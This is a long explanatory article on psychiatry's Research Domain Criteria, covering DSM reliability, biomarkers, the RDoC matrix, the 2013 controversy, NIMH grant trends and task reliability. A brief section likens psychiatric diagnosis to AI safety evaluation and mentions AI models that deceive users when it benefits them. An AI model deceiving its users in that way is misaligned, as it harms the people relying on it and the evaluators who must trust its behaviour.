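# Psychiatry's Research Domain Criteria and the attempt to replace symptom categories with brain circuits

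## How mental disorders are diagnosed and what a biomarker is

The Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) is a framework for research on mental disorders that the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) began in 2009. NIMH wanted to base the study of these disorders, and eventually their classification, on brain circuits and measurable functions instead of symptoms. It hoped to improve on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. The DSM includes no blood test or scan for diagnosing depression or schizophrenia. Its diagnoses are symptom categories, which means that a psychiatrist makes them by comparing the patient's reports and the psychiatrist's own observations with a list in the manual.

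### From theories of cause to checklists

*An insider's view of the new diagnostic and statistical manual* recounts that the first two editions, of 1952 and 1968, described each disorder without specific criteria and used ideas from psychoanalysis, then dominant in American psychiatry, throughout the descriptions. Clinicians who had to decide whether a patient's anxiety came from an unconscious conflict could easily disagree, because they could not observe the conflict.

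*A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* describes the pressure psychiatry was under by the 1970s. Critics such as Thomas Szasz denied that psychiatric conditions were true illnesses. Government and insurers cut their funding for psychiatry, partly because they took its loose classification of disorders as a sign of loose research and wasteful care. In 1972, a group in St Louis around the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze published explicit diagnostic criteria for a number of disorders.

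The third edition, DSM-III (1980), adopted that method. For most disorders, it dropped any claim about cause and listed symptoms, specifying how many a patient must have and for how long. Clinicians who disagreed about the causes of depression could now apply the same criteria to the same patient. *New diagnosis in psychiatry* (McGorry, Hickie and colleagues, 2025) reports that agreement between clinicians improved markedly, at least in research settings, but that this did not make the categories valid.

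### Reliability, validity and kappa

A diagnosis is reliable if a second clinician who interviews the same patient reaches the same conclusion. It is valid if it picks out something real, so that the people who receive it share, say, a course of illness, a response to treatment, a family pattern or an underlying biology. A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid. Nurses with thermometers agree very well on who has a fever, for example, but feverish patients do not all have the same disease. In *Mental Disorders as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, the psychologist Fried (2026) gives the example of fish, which people sort by resemblance with little trouble, even though a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to many other fish.

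A diagnostic category can be reliable but invalid. However, if clinicians cannot agree on who belongs in a category, its members are unlikely to share a biology.

The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two clinicians would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30. If they assigned those diagnoses at random, they would still agree on about 58 patients: 9 diagnosed with depression by both and 49 by neither. If they actually agree on 70, kappa is (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29. Although they agree on 70 per cent of patients, only 15 of the 30 whom the first clinician diagnoses with depression get the same diagnosis from the second.

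Before the fifth edition, DSM-5 (2013), the American Psychiatric Association ran field trials at eleven academic centres. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports the results. Two clinicians saw each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed as they would in ordinary practice and then completed a computerised checklist. For four well-known diagnoses in adults the trials found:

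| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% confidence interval | Sites | The trials' own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 | 2 | very good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34–0.59 | 2 | good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.20–0.35 | 4 | questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02–0.36 | 1 | questionable |

The figure for depression was almost the same as in the invented example. Agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across its four sites, so it depended a good deal on the site. The PTSD figure comes from two Texas sites that treat veterans, where about half the patients qualified for the diagnosis, and agreement might be lower in clinics that rarely see PTSD. The anxiety figure comes from one site and is barely distinguishable from chance.

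How bad these numbers are depends partly on the standard used. The trials' planners counted anything from 0.40 to 0.59 as good. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter published in 2012 before the results were out, objected that other doctors are stricter. In a study of skin lesions in children, for example, researchers had called their own reliability of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor". The planners argued that earlier trials had made the manual look more reliable by using carefully selected patients and highly trained interviewers, whereas theirs took ordinary patients with all their complications. This seems a fair but limited defence. The criteria for major depression had not changed since the previous edition, so new wording cannot explain the low figure, and the older, higher figures probably overstated how well clinicians agree in practice.

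*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, a journal editorial, adds that the trials did not test clinicians who follow a patient for months and revise the diagnosis. It also notes that when adult patients rated their own depressive symptoms twice, the two ratings agreed at above 0.6 on a statistic similar to kappa. The patients' reports were fairly stable, so much of the disagreement over diagnoses may arise when clinicians turn those reports into a yes or a no.

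### One diagnosis, many symptom patterns

The DSM-5 checklist for major depression has nine entries:

1. depressed mood
2. loss of interest or pleasure
3. a change in appetite or weight
4. sleeping too little or too much
5. agitation or slowed movement
6. fatigue
7. feelings of worthlessness or guilt
8. trouble concentrating or deciding
9. thoughts of death or suicide

A patient qualifies with any five during the same two weeks, provided that one of the five is depressed mood or loss of interest. (The symptoms must also cause real distress or impairment.)

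Two patients with major depression may share only one of the nine entries on the symptom list. One might have depressed mood, poor appetite, insomnia, agitation and fatigue, while the other has lost interest in everything, feels worthless, cannot concentrate, thinks about suicide and sleeps twelve hours a day. Their only shared entry is the fourth, sleep disturbance, and they have opposite forms of it. Any two patients must share at least one entry because the diagnosis requires at least five of the nine.

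*The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* (Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda, 2020) reports that 227 combinations of symptoms satisfy the rule. There are 256 ways to pick five or more of the nine symptoms, but the rule excludes 29 of them because they contain neither of the two symptoms of which at least one is required.

*Depression is not a consistent syndrome* (2015), by Fried and the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, is the best-known count of the symptom patterns that real patients report. They used data from STAR*D, a large American trial of treatments for depression, and found 1,030 distinct symptom profiles among 3,703 patients at the start of treatment. Just over 500 of the profiles occurred in only one patient each, and the most common occurred in only 1.8% of the sample. The total can exceed 227 because they counted separately symptoms that the DSM combines into one criterion. Fried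 and Nesse concluded that depression may not be one condition, and that this could help explain why it is so often hard to show a benefit in antidepressant trials.

But counting symptom profiles treats two patients who differ on one symptom out of twelve as being as different as two who share none. The count also depends on how finely the questionnaire divides symptoms, since more questions produce more profiles. *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations* (Spiller, Duek and colleagues, 2024) reports how common each combination was among 155,474 people with symptoms of PTSD, depression, schizophrenia or anxiety. A few combinations were very common and most were very rare. In the depression data, the ten most common covered 55.4% of people, according to a summary by the National Elf Service, *The many faces of mental disorders*. The questionnaires were answered mostly by US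 veterans in care, so the exact shares may not apply to other groups.

Spiller's result suggests that the two patients above are an extreme case permitted by the rules rather than a typical pair. But nearly half of the depression sample was still spread across some two hundred rarer patterns. A researcher who recruits "patients with major depression" for a brain scan gets that mixture, and any group average includes all of it.

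### Several diagnoses in one patient

Comorbidity, the presence of more than one disorder in the same person, is common in psychiatry. *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* reports that around 45% of diagnosed patients meet the criteria for more than one DSM category. According to *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)*, comorbidity rates at age 21 in the Dunedin study, which has followed a group of New Zealanders since birth, were so high that they changed how its researchers thought about diagnosis. At the time, researchers usually excluded people with a second disorder so that they could study a "pure" one. The people they excluded tended to be the most seriously ill.

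Some of this overlap comes from the symptom lists themselves. Fatigue, poor concentration and disturbed sleep all count towards both major depression and generalised anxiety, so a patient with all three already meets part of the criteria for each. Recorded comorbidity also depends on the diagnostic rules. DSM-III let a more severe diagnosis exclude a milder one, which kept recorded comorbidity low, and later editions removed many of these exclusions. But shared criteria probably do not explain all of the overlap. A common cause behind several disorders would produce the same pattern, and symptom lists alone cannot settle which explanation is right.

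Comorbidity can also make diagnoses less reliable. Many patients at the Houston field-trial site met criteria for more than one of PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety. If one clinician records all four and a colleague attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. The Houston kappas roughly fit this pattern, as they were higher for PTSD than for the other three disorders.

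NIMH started RDoC to address the variation within diagnoses and the overlap between them, according to *RDOC at 10*, from the Association for Psychological Science (APS).

### What a biomarker is

Laboratory tests often help doctors diagnose illness in other areas of medicine, but psychiatry has very few such tests. In *DSM Issues*, the psychiatric geneticist Kendler (2014) cites a 2002 review in which experts could not identify any biological marker or gene useful for diagnosing a major psychiatric disorder. Kendler mentions narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, as the exception in DSM-5 because its criteria include a low level of the signalling molecule hypocretin in the spinal fluid. Kendler wanted future editions to include more such tests, provided they met the same standard for improving diagnosis as new symptom criteria.

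A biomarker is a measured biological characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. Even a careful measurement of how a patient feels or functions is not a biomarker. The standard definitions come from the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary by a joint working group of the US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health. Four of the uses it describes for biomarkers matter for psychiatry.

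A diagnostic biomarker shows whether someone has a disease. Doctors diagnose type 2 diabetes from HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects blood sugar over the past two or three months. Researchers evaluate such a test by comparing it with a reference standard, the accepted label for who has the disease. In psychiatry that label is usually the DSM diagnosis, which can be unreliable. If clinicians agree on depression with a kappa of 0.28, a scan that tracked the true condition perfectly would still look mediocre when compared with any one clinician's diagnosis, and a scan that matched that diagnosis perfectly would repeat the clinician's errors.

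A prognostic biomarker indicates the likely course of an illness. For example, pathologists give prostate tumours a Gleason score based on how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope, and a higher score means the cancer is more likely to progress.

A predictive biomarker helps to choose a treatment. For example, women with ovarian cancer who have mutations in the BRCA1 or BRCA2 gene are more likely to benefit from PARP inhibitors, drugs that block one of the cell's ways of repairing DNA. A marker that only forecasts how patients will fare can be mistaken for a predictive one. Suppose 60% of patients with a marker improve on a drug, compared with 40% of those without it. If 45% and 25% improve on placebo, the drug adds 15 percentage points in both groups, and the marker only identifies people who were more likely to improve anyway. Telling the two kinds of marker apart generally requires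 a randomised trial with a control group, in patients with and without the marker.

The last use of a biomarker is to show target engagement, meaning that a treatment changed the process it was meant to change. For example, some cancer drugs block PI3K, an enzyme in a chain of growth signals. Researchers can compare tumour samples from before and after treatment to see whether levels of phospho-AKT, a molecule further down the chain, have fallen. A fall shows that the drug reached its target, but the drug may still not help the patient live longer.

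### Circuits and the size of a link

The measurements that RDoC's founders hoped for come largely from circuits. A circuit is a set of connected brain regions or cells that together carry out a function. The response to threat, for instance, involves the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, along with regions that raise the heart rate and others in the frontal cortex that can reduce the response. Researchers rarely record from the cells in these circuits in living people, and mostly rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of activity.

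A study may report that activity in a circuit "is associated with" anxiety, but that phrase doesn't indicate how strong the association is. Effect size is the strength of an association or the size of a difference. A common measure is the correlation r, which ranges from −1 to +1. An r of +1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, −1 means that one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so an r of 0.5 corresponds to 25% and an r of 0.1 to 1%.

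If a brain measure had no link to anxiety, half of the people who score above the median on it would also score above the median on anxiety. If both measures follow the usual bell curve, a correlation (r) of 0.1 raises that share to 53%, and an r of 0.5 raises it to 67%. A study with thousands of participants can establish beyond reasonable doubt that an r of 0.1 is not zero. That finding may be useful for understanding anxiety in general, but it would be nearly useless for telling a particular patient anything.

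### The same question about AI

People who judge the safety of AI models face a similar question. Much as a clinician goes by symptoms, they can test a model's behavior for dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way under certain conditions, such as deceiving when that is to the model's advantage. The question is whether a claim about a model's dispositions, such as that it will not deceive its users, also needs evidence from the computations inside it.

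## What the Research Domain Criteria proposed and how NIMH carried them out

RDoC began with NIMH's 2008 strategic plan, which set the goal of finding new ways to classify mental disorders for research, using "dimensions of observable behavior and neurobiological measures". Thomas Insel, then the institute's director, had pressed for this goal. According to NIMH's anniversary history, *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders*, the psychologist Bruce Cuthbert approached Insel at a conference that autumn without having heard of the goal. Cuthbert argued that NIMH should study functions such as fear, working memory and reward, because each plays a part in several disorders. A few weeks later, Insel's adviser phoned to ask whether Cuthbert would take a sabbatical to help lead the effort. NIMH started an internal working group in 2009.

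The plan set out four aims under this goal, listed in lecture slides from MGHCME (2020), a teaching programme at Massachusetts General Hospital. NIMH wanted researchers to identify basic components of behaviour that may span several disorders, and to chart the full range of each from normal to abnormal. It also wanted reliable and valid measures of these components, and an account of how genes, brain, behaviour, environment and experience combine in them.

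### Disorders of brain circuits

Insel, Cuthbert and colleagues (2010) introduced the project to psychiatrists in *Research Domain Criteria (RDoC)* and put circuits at its centre. They assumed that mental illnesses are disorders of brain circuits rather than the result of lesions that a neurologist could point to. They also assumed that tools such as brain imaging and electrical recording can identify what has gone wrong in those circuits, and that genetics and neuroscience will eventually yield "biosignatures" that doctors can use alongside symptoms. A future clinician treating what we now call an anxiety disorder might order a brain scan, a genome sequence and a laboratory test of how the patient learns and unlearns fear, and use the results to choose a treatment.

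The argument relied heavily on comparisons with the rest of medicine. Doctors once took diabetes for a single disease, until laboratory tests separated patients who had lost their insulin-producing cells from patients whose bodies resist insulin. Syphilis shows the reverse, since one infection can cause illnesses that look nothing alike. These cases show that symptoms can be a poor guide to the underlying disease, but not that the hidden divisions in psychiatry lie in brain circuits. The paper offers little direct evidence that they do, and it describes the data linking brain function to clinically relevant differences between people as "rudimentary".

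They also said that RDoC would have to be judged by whether the new biological measures predict the course of an illness or the response to treatment. For example, a gene variant might identify anxious patients who will not respond to behaviour therapy, or a scan might reveal a kind of mood disorder that reliably responds to lithium. They were promising the prognostic and predictive biomarkers defined earlier. They added that there were many "ifs" and that the project might fail to change clinical care.

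### The matrix

The best-known part of RDoC is a large table that NIMH calls the matrix. Each row is a construct, meaning a function such as reward learning, and NIMH groups the constructs into domains. Each column is a unit of analysis, meaning a kind of measurement. The cells list things a researcher could measure. For example, the cell for "acute threat" and physiology includes heart rate and skin conductance. The matrix has no entries for disorders such as depression.

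NIMH filled in the rows through five workshops that began in 2011, one for each of the original domains, with 30 to 40 experts at each. According to *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis* (Cuthbert and Insel, 2013), the experts accepted a construct only if there was strong evidence both that it was a valid function of behaviour and that it mapped onto a specific biological system, such as a circuit. They turned down several candidates that met only one of these requirements.

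This rule excludes things that matter to patients but have no known circuit. NIMH's *RDoC Changes to the Matrix (CMAT) Workgroup Update* (2018) reports that the workgroup discussed resilience and the tendency to explain events in a negative way. The group considered both important for mental health but left them out because too little was known about their mechanisms.

A sixth domain, for movement, joined the original five in 2018. NIMH's *RDoC Matrix* now has these rows, among others:

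| Domain | What it covers | Some of its constructs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative valence systems | responses to threat, loss and frustration | acute threat ("fear"), potential threat ("anxiety"), loss |
| Positive valence systems | seeking, enjoying and learning from rewards | reward responsiveness, reward learning, reward valuation |
| Cognitive systems | taking in, holding and using information | attention, declarative memory, working memory |
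| Social processes | dealing with other people and understanding oneself | affiliation and attachment, social communication |
| Arousal and regulatory systems | alertness, sleep and daily rhythms | arousal, circadian rhythms, sleep-wakefulness |
| Sensorimotor systems | planning, starting and stopping movements | motor actions, agency and ownership |

The seven units of analysis, each a column in the RDoC matrix, are genes, molecules, cells, circuits, physiology, behaviour and self-report. An eighth column, "paradigms", lists laboratory tasks. NIMH also asks researchers to consider a person's stage of development and environment, though neither has a column.

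Reward learning is a good row to follow because its definition is fairly precise. It covers how an organism learns which actions and signals predict something good, and how its behaviour changes when an outcome is better than expected. Part of it is the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward someone expected and the reward they got. In the simplest mathematical models of learning, that gap drives the next expectation:

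new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (reward received − reward expected)

Suppose two people expect 40 cents from a choice and receive 60. The one with a learning rate of 0.1 now expects 42 cents, and the one with a rate of 0.5 expects 50. A researcher can estimate each person's rate from a long series of choices and place everyone, ill or well, on the same scale.

NIMH's *RDoC Snapshot* (2018) preserves the row as it stood in May of that year. A selection of its entries:

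| Column | Entries for reward learning |
|---|---|
| Genes | none |
| Molecules | dopamine, acetylcholine, glutamate |
| Cells | neurons that release dopamine; medium spiny neurons, the main cells of the striatum, a region deep in the brain |
| Circuits | ventral and dorsal striatum, amygdala, medial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex |
| Physiology | feedback-related negativity, a change in scalp voltage just after a person learns the outcome of a choice |
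| Behaviour | approaching or consuming a goal object |
| Self-report | short questionnaires that people answer repeatedly during daily life |
| Paradigms | Pavlovian conditioning, the Probabilistic Reward Task |

In the Probabilistic Reward Task, people judge which of two very similar pictures they have just seen, and the experimenter rewards correct answers for one picture more often than for the other. Most people gradually develop a bias towards the answer that is rewarded more often, and the size of that bias is the measure of reward learning.

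The genes cell is empty because NIMH deleted every named gene from the matrix in May 2017. This emptied one of the seven units about six years after the first workshop. NIMH's *Update on Genes in the RDoC Matrix* explains that the field now wanted robust evidence, generally from large studies of the whole genome, and no longer trusted studies of single genes chosen in advance.

A different weakness of the circuits cell is that it lists brain regions without specifying how they connect or what each contributes. Every region listed for habit, a neighbouring construct in the same snapshot, is also listed for reward learning. A researcher who found unusual activity in the striatum therefore couldn't determine from the scan alone which of the two functions was disturbed, and would have to use the behaviour and the task to distinguish them.

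### A study by diagnosis and a study by RDoC

In the traditional design, a researcher who suspects that depressed people learn poorly from reward recruits perhaps sixty people who meet the criteria for major depression and sixty with no psychiatric history, turns away anyone who just misses the criteria, and compares the two groups' average scores on a reward-learning task. A lower average in the depressed group could mean that everyone in it learns a little more slowly or that a third of them learn much more slowly. The study also can't show whether people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia have the same difficulty, because it excluded them.

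Cuthbert and Insel explain that a researcher using RDoC makes two separate decisions. The first is whom to admit, which might be everyone who comes to a mood clinic, along with a comparison group that includes people with mild problems. The second is which measure to sort them by. Here it would be the score on the reward task, and the researcher would ask whether activity in the striatum, symptoms and everyday functioning rise or fall with that score. NIMH has funded roughly this kind of work, including a project on reward learning across mood disorders listed on Grantome, a database of research grants. The applicants criticized earlier attempts to tell ordinary depression from bipolar depression for relying on DSM diagnoses, which they said miss the full range of the construct.

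*Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) describes a completed study in which patients with various anxiety disorders imagined frightening scenes from their own lives while researchers recorded their heart rate and startle response. The researchers ranked the patients by how strongly their bodies reacted and divided them into fifths. Impairment in daily life was greatest among those who reacted least. The researchers could easily have missed this pattern if they had instead compared each diagnosis with healthy controls.

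Morris and colleagues add that diagnosis was only modestly related to the ranking, but this may understate the relationship. About 70% of the most reactive patients had a disorder of circumscribed fear, such as a specific phobia, and a similar share of the least reactive had a disorder such as generalised anxiety. A patient's diagnosis alone would therefore have given a fair idea of which end of the scale they were on.

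A scale also has no natural point at which illness begins. Cuthbert and Insel answer that blood pressure doesn't either, and that doctors set the threshold for treatment from studies of risk and move it when the evidence changes. Cardiologists have those studies, but a senior member of the American Psychiatric Association, interviewed by Pickersgill (2019) in *Psychiatry and the Sociology of Novelty*, pointed out that nobody knows how much "frustrative nonreward" is pathological, so nobody could say when to begin treatment. The interviewee had also read the definition of the term many times without understanding it.

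### The announcement of April 2013

For its first few years, RDoC mostly interested researchers applying for NIMH funding. That changed on 29 April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 came out, when Insel (2013) published *Transforming Diagnosis* on the director's blog. Insel wrote that the DSM was at best a dictionary and that its weakness was a lack of validity, and compared diagnosing by symptoms to building a diagnostic system around the nature of chest pain. "Patients with mental disorders deserve better," Insel wrote, and announced that NIMH would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". A clinical trial might in future enrol all the patients in a mood clinic instead of only those who met strict criteria for major depression.

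Insel's main scientific argument in the post was that biomarkers should not be judged by whether they match a DSM diagnosis. Researchers had been discarding those that did not, which he likened to giving up on electrocardiograms because many patients with chest pain have normal ones. The problem is real, but dropping the diagnosis as a standard also removes the usual way of identifying a bad biomarker, since its defenders can always blame the diagnosis. Insel proposed instead to collect genetic, imaging, physiological and cognitive data, see how they cluster, and check whether the clusters relate to treatment response. That would be a proper test, though hardly anyone could run it in 2013. Insel also conceded in the post that the data for a new system did not exist, and that RDoC was "for now" a research framework and not a clinical tool.

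These qualifications got much less attention than the announcement. In its headline, Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* accused Insel of rejecting psychiatry's "Bible" and replacing it with nothing. Some senior figures supported Insel, including Steven Hyman, a former director of NIMH, who told The New York Times that the DSM was "an absolute scientific nightmare" in which people with one underlying condition receive five diagnoses. Within weeks, however, Insel issued a joint statement with Jeffrey Lieberman, the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association. The statement, reported in Psychiatric News (2013), said that the DSM and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* remained the "contemporary consensus standard" for diagnosis and treatment.

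Pickersgill's interviews with sixteen leading figures in American and British psychiatry show how strong the feelings were. A former leader at NIMH praised RDoC for freeing researchers from the "cognitive tyranny" of the DSM. The editor of a prestigious journal thought its fundamental flaw was that it was an executive decision by people who controlled the money. Others objected that the post belittled treatments that help many patients but weren't derived from a theory of the brain. A senior British psychiatrist said that many American researchers were privately hostile but believed they could not get funding unless they went along. Pickersgill chose these people for their influence, and several had a stake in the DSM or in NIMH's budget, so we can't infer from the interviews how common each view was. Part of the opposition, though, was to how NIMH had introduced RDoC rather than to its scientific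 merits.

### What the leadership later qualified

Cuthbert and Insel's paper of the same year reads quite differently from the blog post. It lists seven ways in which RDoC departs from the DSM, the "seven pillars" of its subtitle. Researchers should start from normal functions and study how they break down. They should treat those functions as dimensions, develop measures that cover the whole range, and use new ways of recruiting and grouping participants. They should give equal weight to behaviour and to circuits. The framework should at first include only well-supported constructs, and should change as evidence comes in. The near-term aim in the paper was to inform future versions of the diagnostic manuals.

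Equal weight is a change from 2010, when Insel, Cuthbert and colleagues called neural circuitry the primary focus and hoped for an effort that would "implement neuroscience-based psychiatric classification". Much of what came later also moved away from that position. In 2022 Morris and colleagues, including Cuthbert, wrote that RDoC was never an alternative to the DSM, because it has a narrower scope and a different purpose. They added that its constructs do not necessarily define valid clinical entities, and that NIMH "never stopped funding research focused on existing diagnostic categories". NIMH's *About RDoC* now states that the framework is neither a diagnostic guide nor a replacement for current systems.

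Morris and colleagues also revised their view of the matrix. They worried that RDoC had come to rely on it too much, that science was moving too fast for anyone to keep it up to date, and that it could become another prescriptive system like the one it was supposed to loosen. They asked researchers to treat its entries as examples and follow RDoC's principles instead. They also accepted that the criteria for admitting a construct could be criticized as under-specified.

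On one point their account of the history is too neat. They write that RDoC's founders deliberately chose the term "units of analysis" over "levels of analysis", so as not to imply that biology is the more basic explanation. The 2013 pillars paper does use "units". But as Psychiatry at the Margins' *RDoC more than a decade later* points out, the 2010 paper used "levels", and described research moving upwards from circuits to clinical differences or downwards to genes and molecules. Insel's blog post also used "level of analysis". The founders may well have chosen the new word carefully, but they did so after they had presented the framework to the profession with the old one. (Whether RDoC really does reduce the mind to the brain is a question for the later section on conceptual arguments.)

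The same essay proposes that there were always two versions of RDoC. In Insel's, mental illnesses are disorders of brain circuits, and genetics and neuroscience will supply a new classification. In Cuthbert's, RDoC is an experimental framework with uncertain prospects, in which behaviour counts as much as biology. The essay infers that Insel was the main writer of the 2010 paper from the order of its authors and its similarity to his blog posts and interviews. The evidence on who wrote the pillars paper is firmer, because its authorship note records that Cuthbert wrote the first and final drafts.

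The distinction explains why critics and defenders of RDoC so often seem to be discussing different things, but it is not a sharp one. Each man co-authored the other's paper, and the cautious pillars paper still calls RDoC "a real paradigm shift" and attributes the failure to validate biomarkers to the diagnostic system. Insel also did not always take the stronger line. In a 2014 editorial, *The NIMH Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) Project*, he acknowledged "continuing confusion" about RDoC's purpose and described an approach that would begin with symptoms but go beyond them. He also conceded that psychiatry still had no biomarker ready for clinical use.

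RDoC kept its original test from 2010 through all of these revisions. Morris and colleagues still hold that researchers can check new ways of grouping patients by asking whether the groups predict prognosis or response to treatment. Giving up the plan for a new manual left fewer grounds for criticizing RDoC, but it can still fail this test.

### What NIMH paid for

Morris and colleagues count more than a thousand papers from grants under NIMH's seventeen RDoC funding calls. The fullest study of the institute's spending is *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (2025), by the psychiatrist Roy Perlis. It covers 8,897 research grants that NIMH first funded between 2003 and 2023, worth $17.7 billion in 2023 dollars. Perlis used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to score each grant's title and abstract for whether the project focused on any of the six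 RDoC domains and whether it was transdiagnostic, meaning that it cut across several diagnoses. He also scored 150 abstracts for each category without seeing the model's answers, and his scores agreed with the model's with kappas between 0.64 and 0.83.

In the table below, a grant can count towards more than one row. The last two columns compare grants that have the focus with grants that lack it, after adjusting for year, type of grant, number of lead investigators and total funding. An odds ratio below 1 means a patent was less likely. A dash means Perlis reported no significant difference.

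| Focus of the grant | Share of grants | Change per year, in percentage points | Difference in publications | Odds ratio for a patent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative valence | 35.3% | +0.2 | – | 0.55 |
| Positive valence | 15.1% | +0.5 | −1.13 | – |
| Cognitive | 31.3% | +0.3 | – | 0.66 |
| Social | 18.1% | +0.3 | −2.23 | 0.11 |
| Arousal | 3.9% | – | – | – |
| Sensorimotor | 6.4% | – | – | – |
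| Transdiagnostic | 20.2% | +1.1 | +2.42 | 0.37 |

The clearest trend is the growth of transdiagnostic work, which rose steadily by 1.1 points a year, or about 22 points over two decades. Perlis interprets the increases, taken together, as a sign that NIMH's promotion of RDoC had its intended effect. This is plausible, but the analysis fits one straight line from 2003, several years before RDoC existed, and doesn't compare NIMH with another funder. Researchers may have been growing dissatisfied with DSM categories anyway.

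The model sorted grants by subject, so it could count a 2004 depression project as negative valence even though RDoC did not yet exist. The $17.7 billion is therefore not the cost of RDoC. For the same reason, the figures are only indirect evidence about the complaint that NIMH forced researchers to adopt the framework. Four in five grants over the whole period were not transdiagnostic, which fits the leadership's statement that it never stopped funding work on existing diagnoses. But Perlis had no data on rejected applications, which one would need to look for signs of pressure.

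The average grant led to 10.7 publications, so 2.4 more for transdiagnostic projects is a noticeable gain. Perlis also calculated an h-index for each grant, the largest number h such that h of its papers each have at least h citations. After five years, the average was 5.3. Cognitive grants scored 0.5 higher than others, positive valence grants 0.5 lower and social grants 1.2 lower. Only 229 grants (2.6%) produced any patents, and the odds of producing one were little more than a third as high for transdiagnostic grants as for others.

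None of these outcomes measures clinical value. Citations depend partly on how many people work on a subject, and Perlis notes that depression may attract more citations than less studied conditions for that reason. A new drug target may be patentable, but a better way of talking to an isolated patient usually is not. A paper on a treatment that halved relapses would count the same here as a paper that nobody could replicate. Finding out whether the money helped patients would require following them, and Perlis says that publications are a narrow definition of productivity.

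### Insel's verdict and the later programmes

Insel left NIMH in 2015 for Verily, a health company that grew out of Google, and moved in 2017 to a start-up called Mindstrong. Around then he told *Wired* magazine, in remarks reproduced in Mad in America's *Thomas Insel Leaves the Google-Spawned Verily for a Start-Up* (2017), that in thirteen years as director he had succeeded in getting "lots of really cool papers published by cool scientists", at a cost of perhaps $20 billion. But "I don't think we moved the needle in reducing suicide", he said, or in reducing hospital admissions or improving recovery for the tens of millions of people with mental illness. He repeated the admission at the start of a later book, according to a news article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. He writes there that he should have been able to help improve the trends in death and disability, "But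 I didn't."

Insel was speaking of NIMH's whole investment in neuroscience and genetics, most of which RDoC did not direct, though people often quote the remark as a judgment on RDoC. The framework was also only about five years old when Insel left, and national suicide rates depend on much besides research. The remark is better evidence that Insel thought it fair to judge research by outcomes. In 2013 he had written that the best reason to develop RDoC was to seek better outcomes, and four years later he could not point to any from the wider programme.

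One of NIMH's more recent programmes, Individually Measured Phenotypes to Advance Computational Translation in Mental Health (IMPACT-MH), starts from behaviour. It funds behavioural measures that must add information beyond a standard diagnosis. In 2013 Insel had warned against rejecting a biomarker because it failed to match a DSM category. IMPACT-MH uses the category differently, as the baseline that a new measure has to improve on. The institute's budget justification for fiscal year 2027 mentions a Precision Psychiatry Initiative, a name that recalls the "precision medicine" that Cuthbert and Insel set as RDoC's long-term goal.

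## Measurement studies: whether tasks and scans measure the proposed constructs

An RDoC researcher who sorts patients by reward learning needs a measure that would rank them in much the same order a few weeks later. Otherwise the new groups are partly random, even if reward learning is real. The measure also has to track reward learning rather than, say, how awake someone is. And because RDoC defines each construct by behaviour and biology together, a task, a scan and a questionnaire for the same construct should roughly agree.

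### Ranking the same people twice

Test-retest reliability is how far a measure ranks the same people in the same order on two occasions. Researchers usually report it as an intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

Variance between sessions comes from shifts that affect the whole group, such as everyone getting faster with practice. Error variance comes from changes that differ from person to person. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means all the variation reflects stable differences between people, and 0 means none of it does. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.4 is poor, 0.6 or above is good, and clinical use requires at least 0.8.

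A precise test can still have a low ICC if the people taking it differ little on what it measures. Suppose two tests both have an error variance of 10 and no shift between sessions. If the variance between people is 40 on the first test, its ICC is 40/50, or 0.8. If the variance between people is only 5 on the second, its ICC is 5/15, or 0.33.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, showed that this happens with some of psychology's best-established tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. The effect is so dependable that a large replication project found it in every attempt. Hedge and colleagues gave this and other tasks to two groups of about 50 students, twice, three weeks apart:

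| Measure | ICC, first group | ICC, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: slowing from a conflicting word | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Flanker: slowing from arrows that point the wrong way | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Stop-signal: time needed to cancel a response | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Go/no-go: responses that should have been withheld | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Impulsivity questionnaire, five scales | 0.70–0.87 | 0.73–0.89 |

A third group did a task in which people see a large letter made of small ones. They identified the large letter faster than the small ones in both sessions, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the size of that advantage was 0.

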